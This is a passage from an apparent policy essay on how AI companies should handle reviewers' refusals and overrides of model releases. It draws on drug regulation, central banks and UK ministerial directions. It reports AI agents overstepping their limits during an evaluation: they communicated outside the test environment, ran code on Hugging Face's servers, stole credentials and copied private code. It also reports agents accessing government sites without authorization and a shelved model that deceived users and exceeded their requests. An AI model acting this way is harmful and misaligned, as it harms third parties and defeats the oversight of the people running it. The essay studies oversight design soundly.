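| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI made the connection only after this disclosure |
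| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI had software to monitor the models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations.

In fairness to the responders, they did not know on 27 June that an attack would follow. But a referral rule should work even when the person who first sees something odd doesn't understand what it means. If the rule had sent every case of an agent communicating outside its test environment to a safety reviewer, the May discovery would have reached one about six weeks before the restart.

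Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, was among those told about the earlier failures. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. If the committee knew in June and let the evaluation continue, its judgement was at fault, but if nobody told it, OpenAI needs a better referral rule. In either case, a control that only covered releases would not have prevented the damage, because the models did it during testing.

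### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI did stop a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

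The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). But OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful at the time. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026).

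The public does not know who at OpenAI made the decision. NPR attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and the decision to the company. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The Safety and Security Committee may have refused the release, or managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee voted. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that governments, rather than a company with a financial interest, should decide whether such models are safe to release.

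The case is good evidence that poor test results can stop a valuable product at OpenAI, but like the committee's earlier delays, it doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive objected. One plausible reason the warning signs counted for more than they had in June is that a launch was scheduled for October, so somebody had to review the results and decide whether to go ahead, whereas the cyber evaluation continued unless somebody intervened.

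OpenAI said it would keep building later GPT-6 versions from the same base model. A body reviewing such a series should treat each version as a new case and include the earlier test failures in its file. Otherwise a team can retrain the model slightly, give it a new number and present it to reviewers who have forgotten why the last version failed.

### If the reviewers do not answer

American drug regulation treats the regulator's silence as permission to test a drug, but not to sell it. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. To sell the drug, the company needs actual approval, however long that takes. The difference makes sense because a trial involves a limited number of patients under close observation, and doctors can stop it.

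A company can use a rough calculation to decide whether to treat a late panel's silence as a refusal. Let *p* be the chance that the panel would refuse the release if it finished its review, *d* the number of extra days it needs, and *H* the number of days of delay that would do as much harm as a release the panel would have refused. Silence should count as refusal when *p* × *H* is greater than *d*. Suppose the panel would refuse one release in 20, and *H* is 40 days. Then waiting is worthwhile if the panel will be less than two days late. If the company is about to publish the model's weights, which it cannot take back, *H* might be 2,000 days, and the company should wait up to 100 days.

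The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out how people respond to the rule. If silence counts as approval, a team gains by sending a 400-page file just before a holiday. If it counts as refusal, reviewers can block a project without explaining why. The company can discourage reviewers from staying silent by recording each missed deadline under the chair's name and putting the case first on the next agenda.

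It also matters when the clock starts. If it starts when the team sends anything, the team can use up the time while holding back the test results. If it starts when reviewers are satisfied with the file, they can ask for more data indefinitely. Zico Kolter says requests for data have delayed OpenAI's models many times, though those requests may all have been reasonable. A fair compromise is to give the panel's secretary two days to list what is missing, and to allow later requests only for questions the new evidence raises.

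### How to put the sign-off into the release system

A release system is the software that sends a finished product to its users. A company can program it to refuse any product without the panel's approval:

1. The system calculates a fingerprint of the product, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file.
2. The panel's secretary signs an electronic approval that contains the fingerprint, the permitted users and an expiry date.
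3. Before release, the system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the product.
4. If the approval is missing, out of date or for a different version, the release does not go ahead.

With this arrangement, nobody has to take an executive's word for what the panel decided. Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

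OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a related control the company has built, which tracks its research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, output also stops. That is the right default for a safety control, but somebody still has to notice a problem and decide to act. A release system that requires sign-off holds the product back until somebody approves its release.

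An engineer with enough access can remove the check from the software. The company can make this harder by requiring two people, one of them from outside the product organisation, to approve any change to the check, and by notifying the panel automatically. The fingerprint shows only that the product is the one the panel approved, not that the team told the panel the truth about it.

### How to check conditions

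A panel will often approve a release on conditions. If the team has to meet a condition before release, the secretary can withhold the signature until the evidence arrives. Conditions that apply after release are harder to enforce, because by then the team has what it wanted. An approval that expires helps. If the clinic panel approves the assistant for 90 days, and renewal depends on records showing that nurses read the drafts, a team that doesn't provide the records will lose its approval.

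A condition for restarting work should address the reason for the stop. After the crash on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server. The patch did not address the agents' behaviour, and three days later they found another way to communicate.

OpenAI set a more demanding condition in August. It kept many workloads related to cybersecurity and to Astra, then an upcoming model, on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the same time, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework did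 not yet specify safeguards for that level, and Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising them.

The company had some excuse, because safeguards for a new capability are hard to write in advance. But if the people who want to restart also write the standard and decide whether they have met it, the condition restrains them very little. The September pause had the same weakness. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but didn't specify a test or who would judge the result. A review body could set the test and provide someone to judge the result.

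New evidence can also undermine an approval that was reasonable at the time. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the version already on the market carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson notes. Reviewers should reconsider the existing approval after a finding like that.

### Urgent cases

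In an emergency, one person should be able to stop a system, because a mistaken stop usually interrupts service for a few hours or days. An emergency release should need at least two people, since the team claiming urgency may just be behind schedule.

Medical research again offers a usable model. Under 21 CFR 56.104, a doctor may use an experimental treatment in an emergency without the ethics board's prior review, but must report the use to the board within five working days. Any later use of the treatment at the same institution needs review, so the emergency doesn't become a standing exemption.

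### A worked rule for the clinic company

The clinic company could put these choices on one page of rules. The time limits are examples, and a company that trains frontier models would probably need longer ones for its full reviews.

| Case | Who decides, and how fast | If nobody answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team reports a change | The panel's secretary decides within 1 working day whether it needs review | It needs review | Some trivial changes wait |
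| New product, or a change the company cannot reverse | The panel, within 10 working days of a complete file | Refusal; first item at the next meeting | Slow reviewers hold up useful products |
| Small change that the company can reverse within an hour | The panel member on duty, within 2 working days | Approval, which the secretary records | Some harmful changes reach patients |
| Claimed exemption from review | The legal department, in writing to the panel's chair, within 2 working days | No exemption | Lawyers' time, and delay when the exemption is genuine |
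| Urgent security fix | The head of security and the panel member on duty, within 4 hours; approval lasts 5 working days | No release | A member always on call, and a few hours' exposure to attack |
| Suspected danger in testing or use | Any panel member or duty engineer can stop the system at once; the panel meets within 2 working days | The system stays off | False alarms |

The ten-day limit is the most burdensome item. If the panel hears 30 full cases a year and each takes all ten days, product releases will be delayed by a total of 300 working days, although the teams can do other work in the meantime. Halving the limit would halve the delay but leave the panel less time to run its own tests, and more cases would end in refusal only because the reviewers ran out of time.

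Approval by silence for small changes is risky because it relies on the company's ability to reverse them. The company can withdraw a bad update within an hour of noticing the problem, but noticing may take weeks if the assistant misses urgent messages and nobody compares its choices with a nurse's. The company should therefore allow approval by silence only where it monitors the results.

False alarms also do more harm in a clinic than in a research laboratory. While the assistant is off, nurses have to sort every message by hand, and some patients will wait longer for a reply. The panel therefore has to meet within two working days, even though the system stays off if the panel misses that deadline.

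## Who may override a refusal, and on what conditions

The clinic company's rules now cover late and silent reviewers. If the panel answers on time and refuses, the original clause still lets the chief executive go ahead by giving written reasons. The company could keep that clause or forbid overrides altogether. It could also require a vote by a higher body, such as the directors, or leave the decision to an outside authority that must act in public.

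### When an override power helps

An override power does good when someone uses it on a mistaken refusal, and harm when someone uses it on a sound one. Let *p* be the share of refusals that are mistaken, *t* the share of mistaken refusals that the company overrides, and *f* the share of sound refusals that it overrides. Let *B* be the cost of wrongly blocking a release, and *H* the harm of a release that the panel was right to refuse. The power helps if

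*p* × *t* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*

Suppose the panel refuses 100 releases and 30 of the refusals are mistaken (*p* = 0.3). The chief executive overrides 18 of those 30 (*t* = 0.6). If each mistaken refusal does 10 units of harm, his overrides prevent 180 units, or 1.8 per refusal. But if he also overrides 7 of the 70 sound refusals (*f* = 0.1), and each bad release does 50 units of harm, he causes 350 units, or 3.5 per refusal. The company would then do better with no override power. To break even, he would have to keep *f* down to about 0.05, which is between three and four of the 70.

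In other words, the ratio of good overrides to bad ones has to be higher than *H* divided by *B*. In the example, it has to be higher than five to one, but the chief executive's ratio is only 18 to 7. A company can at least try to check this ratio because it sees what happens after each override, though it rarely learns what would have happened if it had released a product it held back.

The result depends heavily on whether the company can undo the release. If it can switch the product off the next morning, *H* might be 10, and the override power would help even if the chief executive overrode a quarter of the sound refusals. If the release means publishing a model's weights, *H* might be 2,000, and he would need more than 200 good overrides for every bad one, a record nobody has.

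These numbers are invented, and the people involved will disagree about the real ones. A chief executive who thinks 70 per cent of the panel's refusals are mistaken will conclude from the same formula that his override power helps, even with *f* at 0.1. The formula also treats a refusal as final, although most teams can fix the problem and come back. It ignores how people respond to the override power. For example, reviewers may refuse more freely if they expect someone above them to correct their mistakes. Averages are a poor guide when one release in a thousand could do more harm than all the others together.

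Still, the formula helps compare the four options. A good arrangement corrects most mistaken refusals (a high *t*) and overrides very few sound ones (a low *f*).

### No override

Forbidding overrides, as the American rule on medical research does, sets both *t* and *f* to zero. It suits releases that nobody can reverse, where even a very good decision-maker would make too many harmful mistakes.

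The panel itself then has to correct mistaken refusals, so it needs an appeal procedure. The research rules require the ethics board to give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. An AI company could go further and have different reviewers hear the appeal, because people who didn't vote for the refusal can better judge whether it was a mistake.

A team whose release is refused may also look for a more lenient panel. In 2009, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, sent a fake study of a surgical gel to three private ethics boards. Two rejected it and the third approved it. A real company could then have started the study without anyone overriding the two refusals. If an AI company has several review panels, or can choose among outside reviewers, its rules should bar a team from taking a refused release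 to another panel without disclosing the refusal.

### One senior person

An override by one senior person is fast, and it is clear who is responsible. But that person often wants the product released, and usually hears more from the people who built it than from those who reviewed it.

A recent drug approval shows the strengths and risks of letting a senior official override reviewers. In June 2024 Peter Marks, then head of the Food and Drug Administration's centre for biological products, expanded the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle-wasting disease. His own review staff had recommended against it because the main trial had missed its primary goal. Marks thought other results from the trial showed a benefit, and he explained his reasons in a signed memorandum. In 2025 two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after the treatment. That November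 the agency limited the drug to patients who can walk.

Marks may still have been right to override. The reviewers had mainly doubted that the treatment worked, and the patients had few alternatives and little time. But he had also allowed treatment of a group for whom the evidence was especially thin, and that part of the approval was reversed only after 17 months and two deaths. A narrower override, covering only the patients the main trial had studied, would have made the others wait for more data.

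### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI also leaves the decision to one person. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns model review to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments. For each model the framework covers, the group reads a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, a second report on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

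The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision on the release and accepts any residual risk, so the group only advises. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Schuett and colleagues would not let anyone remove a reviewer over the substance of a decision, but at OpenAI the chief executive can decline to reappoint one.

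Leadership can even decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, this means the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a release by failing to reach a recommendation. That aim is reasonable, since an advisory group could otherwise veto a release just by not meeting. But the rule is broader than necessary, because it also lets Leadership skip a group that is ready to meet and likely to object. A deadline for the recommendation would prevent filibusters without letting Leadership bypass the group.

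The group does have the final say when it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework. This should make it harder for a product team to avoid review by calling a new model a minor update.

OpenAI's chief executive, acting alone, can override the advisory group, but the directors can still stop the release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". This check works only if the directors learn of the disagreement in time, and the framework does not require Leadership to tell them when it rejects the group's advice. Zico Kolter's testimony suggests that in practice the committee does review models before release.

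The framework's rules on decision-making set no grounds, deadline or expiry date for going against the group's advice, and they have no conflict-of-interest rule. OpenAI is more specific about one reason for relaxing its safeguards, which it calls *marginal risk*. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards may do less to protect the world, because attackers can use the other model. OpenAI may then require less of its own models, but only if all of the following hold:

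- It can rigorously confirm what the other developer has done.
- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents two companies that both follow it from lowering each other's standards, because neither can cite a rival that is more careful than itself. But a third company that follows no such rule can still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. At OpenAI, Leadership decides whether the conditions are met.

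### Whether OpenAI has changed the rule

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would change the framework, but gave no date (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Two weeks later, its announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version. In November, OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, or safety report, that still uses the framework's High and Critical thresholds (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). So the 2025 decision rule is probably still in force, although OpenAI could change who decides without changing the thresholds.

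The rule also matters for California's SB 53, because the framework OpenAI published under that law relies on the same decision-making rules. The chief executive could probably reject the advisory group's advice and still comply with the company's published rules.

The Astra case also raised the question of who could lift a stop that the framework itself imposes. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have reached that level, but it did not stop all work on the model, because some Astra training and evaluations already met its new security requirements.

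OpenAI could argue, and may well be right, that its new requirements were the missing safeguards, so the halt no longer applied. But the framework gives Leadership all final decisions and does not otherwise say who decides whether safeguards meet a Critical standard. The chief executive therefore did not need to override the halt, because he could decide that OpenAI had met its conditions.

### Anthropic and the other AI companies

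Anthropic requires more people to approve at least one kind of decision. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has required the company to publish Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. If a report relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose, both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. The strictest check therefore applies to an argument that competing companies are tempted to make, since they can nearly always point to a less careful rival.

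Version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) strengthened the Trust's position by letting it request an outside review of a Risk Report, requiring its approval of the company's choice of reviewers, and requiring that it receive regular briefings. But the Trust also chooses some of the directors, so approval by both bodies may be a weaker check than approval by two unrelated ones.

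The previous version of the policy, 2.2, gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy, the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate. They had to share that decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He understood the models as well as anyone but was also partly responsible for building them.

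Three other companies have published rules on who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (a separate document from OpenAI's of the same name) leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Meta's Frontier AI Framework leaves it to a leadership team. Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the version each row describes.

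| Company | Version | Who reviews | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Company staff, with outside feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3, May 2026 | Company staff; the Trust can request outside review | The board and the Trust, for a report that relies on marginal risk |
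| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | Company governance bodies | The governance body that judges the safety case |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Company staff, who write a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other specialists as needed | A leadership team |

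Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to a binding refusal on paper. If the governance body finds the safety case inadequate, the general release should not go ahead. But the company's senior staff sit on such bodies, and the framework sets out no procedure for overriding them, so it is unclear what would happen if Google's chief executive wanted to release the model anyway. The Microsoft and Meta rules avoid that uncertainty by giving executives the decision from the start, which lets them reject the reviewers' advice without formally overriding anything.

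A company can also get around a refusal by changing its policy. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Most of the changes after the first version were small, and one gave the Trust more power, so the revisions are not evidence of bad faith. An earlier change illustrates the risk better. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the deadline in its policy, which required tests every three months. It then lengthened the interval to six months. The company argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is fair. But a company should apply any amendment only to models that enter review after the change, so that nobody can use one to get a refused model released.

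### A higher body

A company can reduce the number of bad overrides by requiring a second person or body to agree. Suppose the hypothetical chief executive approves 60 per cent of overrides that would correct a mistake and 10 per cent of those that would not. If a second decision-maker is equally good and decides independently, both will approve 36 per cent of the first kind and 1 per cent of the second. The gain per refusal falls from 1.8 to about 1.1, but the loss falls from 3.5 to 0.35, so the power to override now does more good than harm.

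Most of this improvement depends on the second decision-maker being independent. If the directors always follow the chief executive, requiring their vote adds a step without making an override less likely. A supermajority, such as the matching two-thirds vote that Schuett and colleagues suggest, helps only if some directors are willing to vote against the chief executive.

The European Commission, which proposes laws for the European Union, has a procedure of this kind. Before proposing an important law, its staff write an impact assessment, a study of the problem, the options and their likely costs and benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts who work on this full time, then checks the draft. It judges the quality of the evidence rather than whether the law is a good idea. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative.

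In principle, a proposal needs a positive opinion to go forward. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise the study and resubmit it. If the second opinion is also negative, the department can't take the proposal to the commissioners by itself. Under the rules of the 2019–2024 Commission, only the vice-president in charge of relations with other EU institutions could do so, and the commissioners then decided together whether to go ahead.

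In 2016 and 2017 the board gave negative opinions on roughly four in ten first drafts. Second negative opinions have been much rarer, which suggests that most departments improve their studies enough to pass. The board may also be reluctant to refuse the same department twice.

The best-known override involved a law that makes large companies check their suppliers for human rights abuses and environmental damage. The board gave the impact assessment two negative opinions in 2021, partly because it thought the evidence did not show that the problem required such broad measures. The Commission proposed the law anyway in February 2022, after leaving small and medium-sized companies out of its direct scope and cutting back new duties for company directors. The refusals probably contributed to these changes.

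The later history of the same law shows that the Commission could avoid a refusal by skipping the impact assessment, which left it with more freedom than writing a poor one. In February 2025 it proposed to cut the law back. This time it cited urgency and prepared no assessment, so the board had nothing to refuse. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared this and other urgent proposals. An AI company that makes refusals hard to override should make review at least as hard to waive, or its teams will start asking for waivers.

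### An authority that must act in public

Central banks offer a model for overrides that should happen very rarely. In most rich countries, an independent central bank sets interest rates because politicians are tempted to keep them too low before elections. But a central bank can make a serious mistake, and voters cannot remove its governor. Canada and Australia therefore let the elected government overrule the bank, as long as it does so openly.

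Canada adopted its rule after a bitter dispute. It had never been clear who was responsible for monetary policy. In 1961 the government tried to remove James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, because it disagreed with his policies. The Senate rejected the special bill to remove him, and he then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could direct the bank if the two disagreed, and Parliament put a version of this into law in 1967.

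Under section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, the finance minister may issue a directive to the bank only after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be in writing, with specific terms and a set period. The government has to publish it immediately in the official gazette and put it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament returns if it isn't sitting. The bank has to comply. Many people expect that a governor who received a directive would resign, which would do the minister further political harm.

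Australia's rule, in section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act, gives the bank more chance to make its case. The Treasurer and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board sends the Treasurer a written statement of its view. The government can then set the policy by a formal order, but it must tell the board that it accepts responsibility for it. Parliament receives the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement together within 15 sitting days. Unlike the Canadian law, section 11 does not require the order to have an end date.

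No government in either country has ever used its override power. Having to defend an override in public may deter ministers from overruling the bank without a very good reason. Ministers may also get much of what they want without a directive, because they choose the governor, set or agree the bank's inflation target, and can complain to the newspapers. The absence of overrides does not establish which explanation is right, but it does show that a government can keep an override power for decades without using it routinely.

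Australians recently argued about whether the Treasurer should have the power to overrule the Reserve Bank. An independent review of the bank recommended in 2023 that Parliament repeal the power, to make the bank's independence clearer. Former treasurers from both main parties objected that elected politicians should keep the final responsibility for the economy. In September 2024 the Greens offered to support the government's reform of the bank if the Treasurer used the power to cut interest rates. He refused, and Parliament kept the power when it passed the reform later that year. Supporters of repeal could fairly cite the Greens' offer as a sign that the power invites political pressure, and opponents could reply that the Treasurer resisted it.

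An AI company could copy much of this. It could let an outside trust or a regulator authorise a release the panel had refused, but only by a published order with an end date, accompanied by the panel's own statement. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of why a model is dangerous could help attackers, but the public could still learn that the panel had refused, who overrode it and for how long. The process would be slow, and the outside authority would need staff who understand the models. Neither is a great drawback if the company expects to request an override only once every few years.

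### Grounds, deadlines and conflicts of interest

The rules should limit the reasons for which anyone may override a refusal. If the clinic company's chief executive accepts the panel's facts but weighs the risks differently, he is making a judgement that a company can reasonably leave to someone senior. If he thinks the engineers miscounted the urgent messages that the assistant missed, he should ask for an appeal with new tests, since he has no special ability to count them. Lost sales alone should not justify an override, because every refusal loses sales.

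The panel may be wrong about the facts and refuse to admit it. An outside tester, whom the panel and the product team choose together, could settle such a dispute in a few days. This would be better than letting the chief executive replace a test result with his own opinion.

An override should take effect only after two working days, so that the panel has time to point out a mistake and the directors have time to step in. The option to override should expire six months after the refusal, because by then the product and the evidence have probably changed. After that, the team should submit the product again.

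Stops during testing need much shorter limits. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when responders advised that stopping the suspicious agents was not required. A rule like this should also name who can restart the work, and should choose someone other than the person whose experiment was paused.

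An override should apply to one version of the product and a stated group of users, for a limited time. It should end early if its justification fails. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. A company could make an override end automatically when such a condition occurs. For the clinic assistant, the override might end as soon as nurses find that the assistant has missed more than 3 per cent of urgent messages in any week.

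Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because almost every senior person in a company gains from its success. A rule that excluded every shareholder would leave nobody to decide. The company can at least exclude anyone who led the project or whose bonus depends on the launch, and require the others to declare what they stand to gain. If this excludes the chief executive, the decision should pass to the directors rather than to a subordinate.

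The clinic company could apply these limits to all four options as follows. The periods are examples.

| Who may override | Allowed grounds | When | Conditions and expiry | Who must stand aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None; the team may appeal with new evidence | Appeal heard within 10 working days | The refusal stands until the appeal succeeds | Reviewers who voted for the refusal |
| The chief executive | The benefit to patients outweighs a risk that the panel has described correctly | Within 10 working days of the refusal, after a 2-day wait | Only for products the company can switch off; 30 days, with no renewal | The chief executive, if he led the project or his bonus depends on it |
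| Two-thirds of the directors | The same | Within 20 working days, after hearing the panel's chair | 90 days; renewal needs a new vote | Directors who led the project or gain directly from the launch |
| An outside authority | A public need that the company should not judge alone | Within 40 working days, after written statements from both sides | A published order with a fixed end date | Anyone with shares in the company or a recent job there |

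The company can choose different rows for different decisions. It could let the chief executive override refusals for products it can switch off within an hour, and require the directors' vote for products that patients would come to depend on. For anything it cannot take back, such as publishing the model's weights, it could forbid overrides or leave them to the outside authority.

The 30-day limit on the chief executive's overrides is likely to cause the most argument. Clinics will not retrain their nurses for a product that may disappear in a month, so some useful releases will fail for that reason alone. But a longer limit would give the company time to sign up hundreds of clinics, and by then switching the product off would itself harm patients. If the chief executive needs more time, he can use the 30 days to persuade the directors.

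## How to record an override under a named person's responsibility

If the clinic company's chief executive overrides the panel, he has to give his reasons in writing. An email reading "approved, the benefits outweigh the risks" would satisfy that rule, but a year later nobody could tell which version he approved, how much harm he expected or when his permission expired. The British government has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because its ministers can order civil servants to spend money against their advice.

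### The UK ministerial direction

Each British department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four tests for a spending proposal:

- **Regularity:** the department has legal authority to spend the money, and Parliament's approval.
- **Propriety:** the spending meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects, including on conflicts of interest.
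- **Value for money:** the proposal compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry out the plan properly and on time.

The procedure, which the government sets out in *Ministerial Directions* and *Public spending the accountability framework*, runs as follows:

1. The accounting officer checks a proposal against the tests and raises any problem with the minister, who may change the plan.
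2. If the minister wants to go ahead with a plan that does not meet the tests, the accounting officer asks for a formal written direction and explains which test is the problem.
3. The minister gives the direction in writing. From then on the minister, rather than the accounting officer, is accountable for the decision, as the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains.
4. The accounting officer carries out the order and sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The auditor informs the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question officials about spending.
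5. The department publishes the letters as soon as possible, unless there is a public interest in keeping them confidential.

The accounting officer acts as a one-person review body, and the minister who signs the direction is the override owner. The officer also has a selfish reason to ask for the letter, because without it she has to defend the spending before the committee herself. A company could create the same incentive by holding the panel's chair answerable for any release that goes ahead without the panel's approval or a signed override.

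Ministers have seldom needed the power. Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, lists the number of directions reported to the Treasury each year from 1990:

| 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Ministers issued seven ministerial directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, most of them for schemes to support businesses during the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. The average over the previous decade had been fewer than three a year.

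These counts include some directions that involved no real disagreement. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide 'statutory cover'* reports that, before Brexit, the Treasury told departments to seek directions for spending that might lack Parliament's approval. An accounting officer could therefore need a direction for a project they thought entirely sensible. The counts also leave out plans that ministers dropped after a warning. The Institute for Government says ministers normally choose another option at that point, so the procedure may have most of its effect before a minister issues any direction.

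### British Steel and a severance payment

In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel was about to let Britain's last two working blast furnaces run out of raw materials. On Saturday 12 April, Parliament met to pass an emergency law that let the government take control of the site. The business department's accounting officer, Gareth Davies, wrote to the minister that the plan met the tests of regularity and propriety but failed on feasibility and value for money, because there had been no time to check the company's costs or supplies (Davies, in *British Steel*, 2025). He agreed with the plan and said he was not calling it poor value, but lacked the evidence to show that it met those tests. The minister, Reynolds, replied the same day with a direction to "intervene urgently" (Reynolds, 2025, *Maintaining operation of British Steel's blast furnaces*). The department published both letters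 17 days later (*British Steel*, 2025).

An outsider can learn from these two short letters which tests failed, why the decision could not wait and which minister took responsibility. But Reynolds set no spending limit, conditions or end date. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), the department had spent £377 million by 31 January 2026 and still had no clear exit strategy. By 18 June it had given the company £555 million, and the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) found no clear end in sight.

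The intervention may still have been right. Officials had estimated that closure could cost the local economy up to £802 million over five years. The Treasury also approves each transfer of money separately, which gives it some control. But if the direction had expired after three months, the minister would have had to sign a second one, with the figures Davies couldn't get in April.

The letters also leave out earlier advice. The National Audit Office found that on 28 March officials had advised ministers that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and recommended concentrating on help for people who lost their jobs. Three days later the department learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled or diverted, and the new law gave it a power it had lacked in March. Still, anyone who read only the letters would think that officials had liked the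 plan but run out of time to check it. An override record should attach earlier advice, even if circumstances have since changed.

A much smaller case has a more basic gap. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office's accounting officer, Cat Little, asked the Prime Minister for a direction on a severance payment to Chris Wormald, the outgoing head of the civil service. Little (2026) wrote that she could not tell whether the settlement was value for money, but that the Prime Minister could consider the public interest in settling the matter and avoiding distraction from government work. Starmer (2026) repeated those two considerations, said he was satisfied and directed her to proceed.

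The government published both letters the same day, as the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary* (2026) shows, but neither states the amount. Civil Service World's *PM green lights six-figure payout for Chris Wormald* puts it at about £260,000, citing press reports that the government had not denied. When an MP asked for the figure, a minister replied in April that it would appear in the annual accounts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chris Wormald* (2026). Publishing a record promptly is of limited use if it omits the main number. The person who owns an override should also write the reasons for it, but here the official who could not approve the payment supplied them.

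When a direction is kept secret, the accounting officer must show the papers to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and say when she expects to publish them, according to a Treasury answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. But in March 2026 the Treasury would not tell an MP whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026)). An AI company that has to keep some override records secret could still publish the number of overrides and the date it expects to release each record.

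Publication times vary even for ordinary directions. The severance letters appeared the same day, but the British Steel letters took more than two weeks. A company should set a publication deadline in days, because "as soon as possible" leaves the timing to people who may find the record embarrassing.

### Waivers for high-impact AI in US agencies

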